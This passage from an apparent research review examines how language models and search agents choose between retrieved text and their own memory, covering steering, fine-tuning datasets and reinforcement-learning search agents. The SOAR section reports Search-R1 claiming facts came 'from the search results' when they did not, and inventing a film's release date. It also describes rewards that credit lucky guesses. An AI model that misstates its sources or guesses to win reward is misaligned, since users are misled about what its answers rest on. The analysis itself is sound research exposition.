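In layer 16 they found a single direction, a vector *u* of length 1, that carries this preference. To steer the model they replaced the part of the activations *h* that lies along *u* with a fixed amount *c*:

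$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

Setting *c* to 6 made the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. With no written instruction in the prompt, steering reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the same model with instructions. Steering along the same direction also worked on the ordinary instruction-trained Llama, without the special fine-tuning, and reached 73%, far higher than that model reached with written instructions. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

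This is good evidence that a fairly simple internal setting can control whether a model relies on context or memory. It is weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it isn't told which source to use, because the direction comes from contrasting explicit instructions. Steering worked best when the model could copy its answer straight from the text. Models did worse when the passage changed only one step of a calculation and they had to carry the change through to the result.

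A fixed value of *c* also applies one policy, either following the context or ignoring it, to every question. An agent would need to choose the value for each question, which Minder and colleagues leave to future work.

### SPARK

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, train a model to make that kind of adjustment, though they act on the feed-forward blocks instead of a single direction. The original weights stay frozen. Each layer gets a small gate that reads the current activations and scales what the block adds to them. Leaving out a normalisation step, the calculation is

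$$\alpha = 2\,\sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{FFN}(h)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate can therefore mute a block (α near 0) or double its contribution (α near 2). It starts at exactly 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only *w* and *b*, rewarding correct answers in the required format. About half the training examples pair a wrong memory with a passage that has the answer. The rest pair a correct memory with a misleading passage.

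Across six sets of questions with retrieved text, the average score rose from 56.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 75.1 to 75.9 for Qwen3 8B. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer. A separate test of the 8B model sorted questions by which source was right. These are averages over the six sets:

| | Original model | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
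| Only memory right | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Only passage right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Nearly all the gain came from cases where memory was right and the document wrong, which is where one would expect a method for making models faithful to documents to do harm. The model used correct passages as well as before. The visible drop was on MMLU, where the smaller model fell from 60.2% to 59.0%, while the larger one barely changed. Fine-tuning all of the smaller model's weights lowered its score by 5.1 points.

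However, the misleading passages were mild. They were retrieved texts that resembled the question but did not contain the model's answer, so many may have been irrelevant without contradicting anything. A gate could do well by detecting that a passage doesn't answer the question, but this would not help against a tool that returns the wrong actor's name. Some of the improvement also came from rewarding the format alone, which produced about 5 of the roughly 9 points that the smaller model gained in total on three of the question sets.

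The gates contain some information about which source to believe. A classifier given only the 8B model's gate settings could separate cases where memory was right from cases where the passage was right with an AUROC of 0.71, up from 0.50 before training. An AUROC of 0.71 is near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues report for models' confidence in their own answers.

### From one-word answers to agents

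*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the false-capital experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which is consistent with the earlier work. Very few other results were stable. For example, starting the prompt's last line with "Of course, the capital of…" instead of asking a question changed the rate at which Qwen3 14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points.

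Inserting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one older model's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same paragraph lowered it by as much as 39 points. Post-training made one version of Mistral's Ministral 3 rely more on memory and Qwen3 rely on it less. A head or direction that researchers find with one prompt may therefore do something different with another.

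Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test without help, so their apparent deference to the context did not involve a conflict with memory.

Most of this research tests small open models on a single fact about which memory and context disagree, with an answer of a word or two. An agent may read dozens of tool results, some of which it has already summarised in its own words, so an error from the model's memory can enter a summary and later be read as context. Tracing the role of attention heads is much harder in this setting, and the studies of internals that involve tools mostly examine the decision to call one.

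*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict, before the model acted, whether a step needed a tool. The probes were most reliable at flagging necessary calls that the agent might omit. They could alert a supervising program when an agent is about to answer from memory, but the study did not show that changing the signal they read would change the agent's behaviour.

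*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) used activation steering to raise or suppress tool calls in five models and three domains. Suppression worked best when the model could manage without the tool, and was weaker when the model needed outside information or had to ask the user for clarification. That is reassuring, since a model that can't know the answer seems harder to steer away from looking it up. But the study could not explain why steering works, or fully account for tasks in which each call depends on the results of earlier ones.

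## Fine-tuning data that teach agents not to answer from memory

Developers who want an agent to look facts up by default usually fine-tune the model on examples of that behaviour. Whoever writes the examples has to decide what the model should say when a tool returns nothing useful or something that contradicts the model's memory. Published training sets differ on this, and some train models to give opposite answers to the same question.

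### Examples in which the fact is missing

Liu and colleagues wrote some of RAISE's training examples to prevent knowledge hallucination. Their rule is that when a question calls for factual accuracy, the agent should answer from its working memory or a tool rather than from what it learned in pre-training.

If a customer's message links to a property, the program around the model updates the scratchpad before querying the model. The system prompt describes 12 tools. Four cover the house (basic details, layout, price changes and a "value report") and three cover the surrounding community (facilities, price trends and recent sales). The others cover tax rules, loan rules, the local market, recommended listings and the sales consultant's own details. The model calls these tools in a loop like ReAct's, with a limit on the number of rounds.

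Liu and colleagues built the training data in four steps:

1. They selected real chats between customers and property consultants, filtering for length and quality, and anonymised them.
2. They cut each chat at every customer message. Each resulting "scene" has the conversation so far, the new message and the consultant's actual reply.
3. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and tool calls that could lead from the message to the reply, and people checked them.
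4. They added two kinds of scene that the real chats lacked. One kind teaches the agent the limits of its role, since a property consultant has no business writing Python code or suggesting recipes. In the other, the agent uses its tools and still doesn't have the fact it needs.

In an invented scene of the kind with a missing fact, a buyer asks when the building's lift was last replaced. The scratchpad already holds the record for the house, which lists a lift but gives no date. The model reasons that the date might be among the building's specifications and calls Community Information. The tool returns the management company, the green space and the nearest subway station, but nothing about the lift. The model learns to reply that it can't find the date in either record and to offer to ask the management company. A model without this training might have made up a date, such as "2018", which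 would have sounded just as helpful.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, on 848 of the 948 scenes and kept the other 100 for evaluation. People scored each reply from 0 to 2. For factuality, 0 means the reply contains false information, 1 that it is mostly accurate and 2 that it is completely accurate.

| Agent using the RAISE design | Factuality | Specificity | Tool calls per question |
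|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat, prompted | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat, fine-tuned | 1.90 | 1.87 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 1.92 | 1.95 | 0.80 |

A factuality score of 1.66 out of 2 means that the 100 replies lost 34 points in total. After fine-tuning they lost 10, which could be ten minor errors or five false replies. GPT-4 lost 8, which is too close to the fine-tuned model's 10 for a test of this size to show which is more factual.

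Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the missing-fact scenes, so the effect of those scenes is unknown. The same 848 examples also taught the model the tools, the output format, the role and a style of reasoning, any of which could have made its replies more accurate. Liu and colleagues also compared five agent designs, and factuality after fine-tuning was 1.79 for a plain ReAct agent and 1.90 for one with both a scratchpad and retrieved examples. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing-fact scenes either, because all five training sets came from the same scenes.

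Two of the measures could count against an agent that had learned to abstain. The specificity scale gives 0 to a vague answer without details, and a reply such as "the date is not in our records" contains few details. The paper also counts fewer tool calls as greater efficiency. Often the skipped call was unnecessary because the scratchpad already held the answer, but an agent that skipped a call because it had copied the construction year from an old exchange about a different house would look equally efficient.

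Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, did test the effect of their added examples, which covered the related case where the agent has no suitable tool to call. Existing training sets for agents consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools and tasks with the right tools supplied. Models trained on them tended to call tools that did not exist, or to write in the format of a tool call when a plain reply would do.

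Chen and colleagues took 761 requests from an existing collection of tool-use tasks and had GPT-3.5 answer them without tools. They then attached irrelevant tools to half the requests. In one example, a blogger asks for the price history of a cryptocurrency called The Sandbox over the past week, three months and year, and the prompt includes no tools. The target reply explains that the model has no real-time data and recommends two price-tracking websites.

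They added these "negative samples" to about 25,000 examples of agents at work, and trained Llama 2 7B with and without them. The samples raised the model's score from 84.5 to 89.1 on Agent-H, their test of whether a model calls tools when it shouldn't. Its score on a general test of tool use barely changed, from 66.3 to 66.0. So a few hundred refusals reduced improper tool calls without noticeably discouraging the model from using tools when it had them.

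However, Agent-H detects failures by searching the reply for phrases such as "Thought:" or "I will use". It would miss a price for The Sandbox that the model invented and stated in a plain sentence. The result is therefore good evidence about tool hallucination but little evidence about knowledge hallucination, even though the cryptocurrency example would be a reasonable way to teach a model to avoid both.

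### Examples in which the text contradicts memory

When a fact is missing, the model has at most one candidate answer, but when a passage contradicts its memory it has two, and whoever builds the training data must choose which one the model should give. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, put relevant context first, the model's memory second and irrelevant context last. They count a passage as relevant only if an answer follows logically from it, so a passage on the right topic can still be irrelevant.

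Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, turns one question into several examples. The question here is, in which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance? The first two rows use the paper's example, and the others follow its format.

| Passage shown to the model | Reply the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Says that they met in Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
| The same passage with Hungary changed to Russia | Russia (from context) |
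| An unrelated passage | The model's own closed-book answer (irrelevant context) |
| No passage | The model's own closed-book answer (empty context) |

In the last two rows, the model learns to repeat its own remembered answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the target were instead a correct answer that the model neither remembered nor could find in the passage, training would push the model to state a fact it had no basis for and teach it that it can ignore the passage.

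Li and colleagues measured this effect by varying the number of such examples in training data that contained no altered passages. They tested the models on false passages about facts that all five of their models knew. A T5 model with roughly 11 billion parameters followed the false passage 37% of the time when trained on the most mismatched data and 69% of the time when trained on the least. For PaLM 62B, the figure rose from 15% to 52%. The same problem could arise in data like RAISE's, because a human consultant sometimes knows things that no tool returns. If the consultant's real reply gives the year of a renovation and nothing in the scene supports it, the example teaches the model to give years without a source.

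When its fine-tuning data included the altered passages, PaLM 540B followed false passages 24 times as often as the same model with conventional fine-tuning. It was also six times as good at ignoring irrelevant passages. An answer passes that second test if its words don't come mainly from the passage, so an invented answer would pass as well as a remembered one. Training on false passages did not seem to make the model memorize the false answers. When asked without a passage, PaLM 540B gave those answers 0.7% of the time after training and 0.6% before.

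The method has two drawbacks for an agent. It needs a new training set for each model, because the model's own answers are part of the data. It also doesn't teach the model to abstain. If the property database returned an empty row, an agent trained this way would guess the construction year and add a note that the context was empty. The note is useful, but Liu and colleagues wrote their missing-fact scenes to prevent such guesses.

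Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, avoided having to choose. They trained T5 models to give two answers every time, one from the passage and one from memory. The paper's example asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania:

| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Says that Ukraine borders both | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same passage with Ukraine changed to Brazil | Brazil | Ukraine |
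| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| About an ancient Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The training set had 30,653 examples with altered passages and 85,540 of each other type. There were fewer altered passages because the researchers could alter only those where the answer was a name. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave the passage's answer for 66.8% of altered passages when trained only on ordinary passages, and for 84.9% when trained on all four types of example. Training on all four types lowered its accuracy on unaltered passages by about one percentage point.

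The different types of example reinforced one another. A two-answer model trained on empty and random passages, but not on altered ones, recognised only 36% of random passages as unanswerable. For the rest, it gave the same answer in both places, usually one from memory. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, it recognised 99.5%. Examples of contradiction seem to help a model notice when a fact is missing. These random passages were very easy to spot, though, whereas a search engine is more likely to return a page about the right development but the wrong building.

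The answer labelled as memory did not reliably reflect what the model remembered. When Aharoni and colleagues asked the model to name a man on the television series *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, it "remembered" Scott Disick with one version of the passage and Kanye West with another. Both appeared on the show, but an answer from memory shouldn't change with the passage. With no passage, the remembered answers were right 31% of the time. On questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, they were right only 7% of the time. Much of this "memory" was therefore learned from the fine-tuning examples, which were meant to reveal what the model already knew.

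A version that gave a single answer followed altered passages just as well, at 85.0%. The second answer did not improve the first, but it showed the user the disagreement, which none of the 120 responses that Varlamov and colleagues inspected had done.

### Adding a rejected answer

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only what to write, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For any answer *y*, let ρ(*y*) be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before training. This ratio measures how much more likely the answer has become. DPO minimises the average of

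$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes.

At the start ρ is 1 for both answers, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the fraction becomes 4, and with β = 0.3 the loss falls to about 0.51. The loss depends only on this fraction, so it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. The formula does not take into account which answer is true, so whoever builds the pairs has to make the true answer the preferred one.

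In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built training pairs in which the preferred answer always follows the passage. One example asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The passage falsely states that Moore is a US citizen and that the US president is Željko Komšić, who is actually a Bosnian politician. The preferred answer uses the passage's claims to reach Komšić, while the rejected answer uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

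The table shows how often each model gave the passage's false answer to questions that need a single fact. The prompt in the second column presents the passage as somebody's opinion and tells the model to follow it.

| Model | Original | With prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
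| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

DPO clearly taught the models to follow these passages, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers had almost no effect. Bi and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches this better because it compares two answers. But Li and colleagues had obtained large gains from supervised fine-tuning alone, so the weak result here may be partly due to the particular data or settings.

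They also checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the models' accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most. The models took this test without a passage to read, so the result shows that they kept their knowledge, but not that they would still use it when a document was wrong.

In this benchmark, a model that followed every false passage would get a perfect score. GPT-4o came last of the eight models tested because it gave the false answer only 12% of the time and the true one 57% of the time. Varlamov and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as retention and ranked GPT-4o first. A reply that mentions the original answer also gets no credit for following the passage, even if it names both Komšić and Charles III to point out the conflict.

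Bi and colleagues' goal makes sense for some products. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about the notice period wants the period in the contract, even if it is unusual. The goal makes less sense when a user asks who the head of state is.

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds training pairs that teach a model to ignore irrelevant text. Its example is a question about the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, asked of a model whose answer from memory is Joe Biden.

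| Retrieved text | Preferred answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden has withdrawn, Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, and Mark Kelly may be her running mate | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden; Mark Kelly |
| In 1968 Lyndon Johnson withdrew and Hubert Humphrey replaced him | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey |

In the first row, a model that answers "Joe Biden" has ignored the text, and one that answers "Mark Kelly" has taken the wrong name from it. The second row trains the model to fall back on memory when the text does not answer the question. But Biden had left the race by then, so the preferred answer is out of date. The full reply states that the supplied text did not help and that the answer comes from the model's own knowledge, but it doesn't warn that this knowledge may be old. An agent with a search engine should search again instead of answering from memory.

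Zhang and colleagues built each prompt from four documents, at most one of which contained an answer, and trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO. "Uses text" is how often the model gave the answer in the text when that answer conflicted with its memory. "Uses memory" is how often it gave its remembered answer when the text was irrelevant. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is true.

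| Training | Baichuan2 7B: uses text | Baichuan2 7B: uses memory | Llama 2 13B: uses text | Llama 2 13B: uses memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 9.8% | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| Supervised only | 71.1% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 80.6% | 38.8% | 76.1% | 44.6% |
| The same, with answers of unequal length | 54.5% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and for Llama 2 the DPO stage added very little. Imitation can therefore work well when the examples cover both relevant and irrelevant text, contrary to what Bi and colleagues found. But both models still failed to give their remembered answer in more than half of the cases with irrelevant text.

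The last row is an example of preference data teaching a model something the data's designers did not intend. In the first version, the preferred answers were often longer than the rejected ones. Replies that ignored the text and answered from memory were also long, because they included explanations, so the model learned to favour such replies and ignored useful text much more often. Rewriting all the answers to similar lengths fixed this.

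Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio of pairs that penalize ignoring the text to pairs that penalize using irrelevant text, from 1:5 to 5:1. More of the first kind made the model use text more often but also made it easier to distract. More of the second kind made it harder to distract but less likely to use text. They settled on equal numbers.

### What a model learns when one source always wins

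KnowPO teaches a model to judge whether a text is relevant, and to always follow a relevant text over its memory when the two conflict. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning and Context-DPO also teach a model to always follow the relevant text in such conflicts. A model cannot learn from these examples that a relevant source may be wrong, because none of them rewards it for saying so.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, tested this weakness directly. Qwen2.5 7B first answers a question with two possible answers, and a source then asserts the other one. If the source is reliable, the model should change its answer. If the source is right only half the time, it is no better than guessing, and the model should keep its answer. It should also keep its answer when someone insists without giving evidence.

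The researchers first trained the model on a standard kind of preference data, which rewards resisting insistence without reasons and accepting a source that gives reasons. The data do not distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. The researchers then varied the weight given to accepting such a source.

| Weight on accepting a source | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source | Resists bare insistence |
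|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% | 16% |

Changing the weight made the model more or less likely to accept sources in general, but no setting made it good at both accepting reliable sources and rejecting unreliable ones. At a weight of 0.5, the trained model was worse at both than the untrained one.

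Yang and Yeung's solution was to put the reliability of the source into the data. Suppose the model has confidence *p* in its first answer and the source is right with probability *r*. After the source contradicts it, the odds in favour of the first answer are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}$$

which is below 1 exactly when *r* is greater than *p*. The model should therefore switch if the source is more reliable than its own first answer. With a source that is right 75% of the time, a first answer held with 70% confidence drops to 44%, so the model should switch. One held with 80% confidence drops only to 57%, so it should stay. Because the right action depends on both numbers, the model can't succeed by memorising which sources to trust.

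After DPO on examples with different combinations of *p* and *r*, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training and 72% when the prompt stated the rule but the model had no training. The more confident the model was in its own answer, the more reliable a source had to be for the model to rely on it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies reached only 50%. A second preference method did as well as DPO, and the effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

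The skill was fairly narrow, though. Accuracy fell to 66% for reliability values not in the training data, and to 43% when the source described its record as, for example, "about 3 of 4" cases instead of 0.75. The trained model also changed its answer slightly less often than it should have. More seriously, it relied on the source's stated reliability even when a separate audit gave a different figure. A web page could exploit this by claiming to be 95% accurate, and most honest tools don't state a figure. The model's confidence in its first answer also came from clues supplied in the test. Applying the rule to its own memories would probably be harder, because the model would have to estimate *p* itself.

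### Training data with examples on both sides

In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary factual questions, with some examples in which the supplied text is right and the model's memory is wrong, and others in which the memory is right and the text is misleading. In their method, TRACE, the model being trained proposes answers to each question, a stronger model criticises them, and a third model decides when to end the debate, which lasts at most five rounds.

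The debates supply the training examples. If the model starts with a right answer but abandons it after reading a misleading passage, the first answer becomes one to imitate and the later one becomes one to avoid. If the model starts out wrong and the passage has the right answer, the roles are reversed. The loss raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of the incorrect ones seen in the debate. After training, the model answers alone.

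Huang and colleagues tested their models on data adapted from Bi and colleagues' benchmark, but reversed the scoring. They gave credit for the true answer, so following a false passage counted as a mistake. The table shows the percentage of single-fact questions answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: right passage | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong passage | Llama 3.1 8B: right passage | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong passage |
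|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt, no training | 74.4 | 11.3 | 76.4 | 24.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.7 | 22.0 | 73.8 | 35.9 |
| TRACE | 86.9 | 37.5 | 91.9 | 44.9 |

Without any passage, the untrained models answered about 32% and 43% of the wrong-passage questions correctly from memory. With TRACE, wrong passages no longer lowered the models' accuracy below these levels, and the models used right passages better than before. This is much better than the trade-off in Yang and Yeung, where any gain with one kind of passage meant a loss with the other.

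Some of the gain came from preventing cut-off answers rather than from better judgment about sources. The tests require an exact match with the expected answer, and fine-tuned models sometimes stopped too early, writing "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom". TRACE adds a loss term that discourages this. Removing that term lowered the average score by 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 points for removing the debates.

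TRACE also did less well with a more realistic mix of useful and distracting passages. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 scored 31.2% with TRACE, 33.6% with plain supervised fine-tuning and 37.1% with the best competing method. Huang and colleagues left out every question for which neither the passage nor the model's memory had the right answer, so their models had no practice at abstaining, which the agent in the lift example needs to do.

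The choice of training examples can matter more than the loss. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO formula and changes only the preference pairs. It collects cases in which the original model followed a misleading hint, pairs each with a truthful response, and balances these with equal numbers of examples from three matched control conditions. The paper argues against targeting only resistance to misleading hints, because a model that distrusts every hint would get a perfect score on a test that contains only misleading ones.

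Varlamov and colleagues also trained on balanced data, but the training failed on two of their four models and generally made models less willing to abstain.

Examples that reward abstaining can also teach a model to abstain when it should answer. Aharoni and colleagues looked at 73 questions that their fully trained model got wrong and a conventionally trained one got right. In eight of them, the model had declared the question unanswerable although the answer was in the passage. That is a small share, but their unanswerable examples used empty or random passages. A model trained on unanswerable examples with passages closely related to the question has to make a much finer distinction, and could end up refusing more questions that it should answer.

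*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tries to control both errors by pairing each question with one passage that contains enough information to answer it and one that does not. It trains the model with rewards instead of fixed target answers. With the insufficient passage, the model is rewarded for abstaining and penalized for answering. With the sufficient one, a correct answer earns the most, a wrong answer earns less, and abstaining earns the least. This should discourage needless refusals, but it also teaches the model to guess whenever the passage appears to contain the answer. If an agent misreads a long property record, for example, the buyer might have preferred an admission of uncertainty to a wrong answer.

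## Reinforcement learning experiments on when to search and what to believe

Fine-tuning an agent on examples requires someone to decide what it should do in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The agent can learn from the scores when to search, without anyone specifying it, but it can also learn any other habit that raises them.

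### How Search-R1 learns to search

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in this way, and later work uses their agent as a standard comparison. A single attempt, called a trajectory, goes as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge. It can search as many times as it wants.
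2. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the surrounding program runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. The program adds the three best-matching passages to the context, and the model continues from there.
4. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit of four actions.
5. The program awards 1 if the answer exactly matches the expected one and 0 if it doesn't.

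This is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final answer. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the reward encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

The training adjusts the model only on the text it wrote and excludes the retrieved passages, much as the training of Zhao and colleagues' limited memory models excluded the values their database returned. Without this exclusion, the 7B model's average accuracy on seven question sets was 34.3% instead of 43.1%. An untrained version scored 18.1% without search and 30.4% with a single round of retrieved passages. A version trained with the same kind of reward but no search engine scored 27.6%.

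One question was about the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious. The version without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that it was Britney Spears's, then searched for her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi. Search-R1 searched more often as training went on, although the reward has no term for searching.

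Accuracy was highest with three passages per search, at 43.1%, compared with 37.5% with one and 40.0% with five. Jin, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the extra passages were often irrelevant and taught the model to make less use of retrieved text.

### Equal credit for reading and guessing

A reward of 1 means little until the program knows whether it is better than usual for that question. By default, Search-R1 estimates this with a second model that learns to predict rewards. The researchers also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the later studies use. GRPO samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

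$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes the text in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text in attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to find out when a house was built. The right answer is 2020.

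| Attempt | What the agent does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the house's record and reads the year | 2020 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Opens a page about the neighbourhood, finds no year and guesses | 2020 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Opens the same page and guesses | 2015 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Opens the record but gives the year of a renovation | 2023 | 0 | −1 |

The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The lucky guess in B gets as much credit as the answer in A, which the agent read from the source. D is penalized as much as C, so training discourages D's good choice of document along with its misreading.

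Over many houses, reading the record would still earn more reward than guessing, because guesses at a construction year are rarely right. The reward is more misleading for well-known facts, because an agent that fills gaps from memory will often get them right, and the habit may carry over to questions where its memory is poor.

### IKEA's bonus for using memory

An early attempt to improve on the outcome reward made this imbalance larger, because its aim was to save searches. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, describe an agent called IKEA that should use its memory where it can and search only where it must. For an attempt with *n* searches, the reward is

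$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + b\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{n_{\max}}\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\[1ex] s & \text{if it is wrong and } n > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *b* is the largest possible bonus for a right answer, and *s* is a much smaller bonus for searching but not answering correctly. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

The training questions matter as much as the formula. A model would learn never to search if it could answer all of them from memory, and always to search if it could answer none. The researchers therefore asked the model each question several times closed-book, labelled the question easy if at least one answer was right and hard otherwise, and trained on equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

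The instruction-trained 7B version made 51% fewer searches than Search-R1 (0.91 per question instead of 1.85), and its accuracy was higher (50.1% instead of 45.0%). The 3B version made 35% fewer searches and was 2.5 points more accurate.

But only one of the four versions, the instruction-trained 7B one, clearly learned to judge when it needed to search. It averaged 0.56 searches on easy questions from PopQA and 1.09 on hard ones. The other three had learned to search once and then answer. On two sets of single-fact questions, they averaged between 1.00 and 1.02 searches per question, whether the question was easy or hard.

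Some of the reduction in searches may also come from the instructions. IKEA's prompt encourages the model to use its own knowledge when it is confident, whereas Search-R1's sets no limit on searching. *AdaSearch* (2025), which compares several rewards of this kind, likewise gives the methods meant to reduce searching a prompt that tells the model to "make every search call count".

IKEA's reward is also the same whether an agent knows an answer or guesses it by luck. If *b* were 0.3 and the limit were three searches, an agent that correctly guessed 2020 without searching would earn 1.3, while one that looked the year up with one search would earn 1.2. The easy label has a similar flaw, since one lucky answer is enough to mark a question as known.

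Other systems go further in favouring memory. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes R1-Searcher++, which rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, then trains the model on the rewritten text so that it needs fewer lookups later. That could work well for a construction year, but an asking price learned this way would soon be out of date.

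### SOAR and fabricated evidence

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, tackled the opposite problem, which they call evidence fabrication, where an agent searches but then relies on something the search didn't return. In one example, Search-R1 was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803. It retrieved three documents that gave the price, the date of the treaty and the date of Senate ratification, but not the place of signing. It then wrote that it knew "from the search results" that the treaty was signed in Paris.

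Paris is correct, and the model very probably remembered it, but its claim about the source is false. A user who trusted the answer because it seemed to come from a document would unknowingly be relying on the model's memory. In another example, the user asked which of two films came out first. Search-R1 found the release date of only one, made up 1978 for the other, and gave the wrong answer.

SOAR separates the two sources before the agent can mix them up:

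1. The agent writes a search query, and the search engine returns three documents.
2. At the same time, the program shows the model the query alone, without any of its earlier reasoning, and asks it to list relevant facts from memory.
3. The agent receives both results in one information block, with the documents labelled "external" and the recalled facts "internal".
4. Before answering, it has to declare which of the two it is using.

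The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{source}}$$

where each *R* on the right is 1 or 0. $R_{\text{source}}$ is 1 if a simple text match finds that the answer agrees with the source the agent declared.

Suppose all four attempts at the house question follow the format and declare an external source. A earns 1.3 and B earns 1.2, because 2020 isn't on the neighbourhood page. C earns 0.2. D could earn 0.3, since 2023 does appear in the record and a text match doesn't detect that it is the wrong year. The advantages become about +1.09, +0.90, −1.09 and −0.90. B still gets most of the credit that A gets, but reading is now rewarded slightly more than guessing, and misreading is penalized slightly less than inventing an answer.

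SOAR rewards the agent for labelling its source correctly, whether that source is a tool or memory. If the model's own list of facts had included 2020 and B had declared "internal", B would have earned as much as A. The agent has to learn which source to use from the reward for right answers.

To measure fabrication, the researchers gave the agents' reasoning to GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the reasoning actually depended on facts in the information block. They told the judge to ignore whether the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of responses from agents based on Qwen2.5 3B that the judge labeled as fabricated.

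| Agent | Among right answers | Among wrong answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| SOAR without the source reward | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| SOAR | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

IKEA's fabrication rate was about 13%, so its bonus for using memory didn't lead to more fabrication than Search-R1's plain reward. By these figures, separating the two sources accounts for more than three quarters of SOAR's improvement over Search-R1, although the paper calls the source reward the main driver of faithfulness.

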